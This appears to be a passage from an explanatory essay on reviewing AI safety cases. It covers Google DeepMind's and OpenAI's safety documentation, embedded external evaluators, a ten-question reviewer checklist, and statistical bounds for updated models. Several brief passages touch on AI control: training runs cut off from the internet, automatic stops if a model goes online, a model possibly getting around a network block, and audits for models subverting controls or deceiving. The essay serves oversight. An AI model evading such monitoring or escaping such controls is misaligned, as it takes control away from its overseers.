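Google DeepMind set no numerical target for reducing the risk and didn't link its tests to a required level of confidence, so a reviewer couldn't decide how much testing was enough. The safety case also covered the model's "immediate successors" for four months, with no measurable conditions for when it would stop holding. Barrett and colleagues would tie a safety case's validity to a model version, a deployment context and capability thresholds. They would reassess it after a model update, a jump in capability, a change in the scope of deployment or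 new information about threats.

Their reason for wanting these triggers is good. The safety case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, but some of them, such as planning and awareness of its situation, also make a product more useful. Google DeepMind was therefore probably improving abilities that its safety case required the model to lack.

The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, and said its gaps reflect the state of the field. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, though they weren't sure Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. If it was only a research paper, the missing targets matter less. But the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, so readers could easily take it as support for releasing the model.

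Other companies also lack clear targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, but an outsider can't compare an upper bound with an unpublished limit.

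### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese news site, describes the procedure. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run. The procedure therefore includes a search for defeaters and a trigger for reopening the case. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting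 the guidelines into practice.

OpenAI has also described what happens when a model leaves its permitted conditions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models have no internet connection during training, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A safety case would still need evidence that the monitoring detects escapes, and a reason to think 35 seconds is short enough, since a model can take many actions in that time.

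A company can also change its limits after a worrying result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The new rules may be stricter, but a reviewer should still see Astra's results against both the old and new thresholds, because a threshold set after the results has the same weakness as a post-hoc envelope.

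Outsiders are starting to check some of these claims from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may also publish the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it could not check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

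Access of this kind is especially useful for a post-hoc envelope because an assessor can't tell from the finished model how the developer chose the envelope, when it fixed the boundary or who saw the validation data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about risks that depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, an approach that would suit the seven claims above.

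OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors. He adds that Altman made the promise after Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Barrett and colleagues note that METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

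### The reviewer's questions

Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for evidence that it is safe. Each reviewer should read the case alone before discussing it with the others. The team found serious gaps early on and could have asked for the missing information before spending more time on the evidence. The questions below therefore start with the quickest to check.

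1. What decision does the case support, and for which version, users and tools? Stop if the developer can't say, or if the tested version differs from the one it will deploy.
2. What failure rate is acceptable, and with what confidence? Stop if there is no number, or if the developer chose it after seeing the results.
3. What else did the developer test? Stop if it kept no record and has no fresh test.
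4. Who can confirm when the developer fixed the envelope? Stop if the only proof is a file that the developer could have edited.
5. How many validation tests has the developer run, including on earlier envelopes? Stop if it left out a failed one.
6. Do the test cases come from inside the envelope, in realistic proportions? Stop if the main evidence concerns conditions the developer excluded, as in the sepsis drug's trial in lower-risk patients.
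7. Does the bound survive a recount that allows for related runs and disputed failures? Stop if it rises above the limit.
8. How does the system recognise the boundary, and what does it do there? Stop if nobody has tested both.
9. What would reopen the case, and who decides? Stop if the answer is "continuous monitoring" with no threshold.
10. Which part of the case is weakest? Stop if the developer says there isn't one.

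Stopping approval doesn't have to end the project. The developer can often answer the first two questions in a week, but a bad answer to the fifth or sixth will probably require another test.

### When models change faster than tests

Many developers will object that they can't repeat all this for every new model. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took three months, and the case was meant to cover the model's successors for only four months. Some companies also build products on another company's model, which may change without notice.

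A developer can respond by making narrower claims that cover fewer tools and users, which leaves fewer cases to test. It can also rely more on limits enforced by other software, such as a network block, which stays the same when the model changes. A more capable model may find a way around the block, so the developer still has to test it against each new model, but it doesn't have to repeat everything else.

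Assessors can also examine the company instead of each model, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* does. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of product releases. Such an assessment can check monitoring and procedures that many versions share. A claim about a failure rate still needs results from the version in use, or a good argument for carrying over older results.

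Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for applying evidence from an old version of a system to a new one. The developer shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and that indicators measured in service remain within limits it set beforehand. The comparison is weak if the test is small. A version that failed six times in 200 runs would not be significantly worse than one that failed twice in 200, although its observed failure rate is three times as high.

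For simple decisions, a developer can make a stronger argument by counting disagreements. Suppose a model that approves or rejects expense claims was wrong on 20 of 2,000 fresh cases, and the limit is 2%. The company runs the old and new versions on 10,000 other recent claims, and they disagree on 30. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only when the two disagree, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

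The company calculates 97.5% upper bounds of 1.54% and 0.43% for the two parts. Adding these gives 95% confidence that the new version's failure rate is below 1.97%, without anyone having to work out the right answers to the 10,000 claims.

This assumes that both sets of claims are typical of those the new version will receive. It also uses up nearly all the margin, so the next update will need a fresh test unless it agrees with the old version almost perfectly. The method is much less useful for agents that carry out long tasks, because one different step can change everything that follows.

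If a developer can neither narrow the claim nor show that the existing evidence applies to the new version, it has to delay the release. If the old version is still safe to use, users only have to wait longer for the improvement. But if it has a serious security flaw, keeping it in service may be worse than replacing it with the untested version, and the developer may have to restrict or suspend the service until it has tested the repair. A company that builds a new version every month but needs two months to test one can still release every second version.
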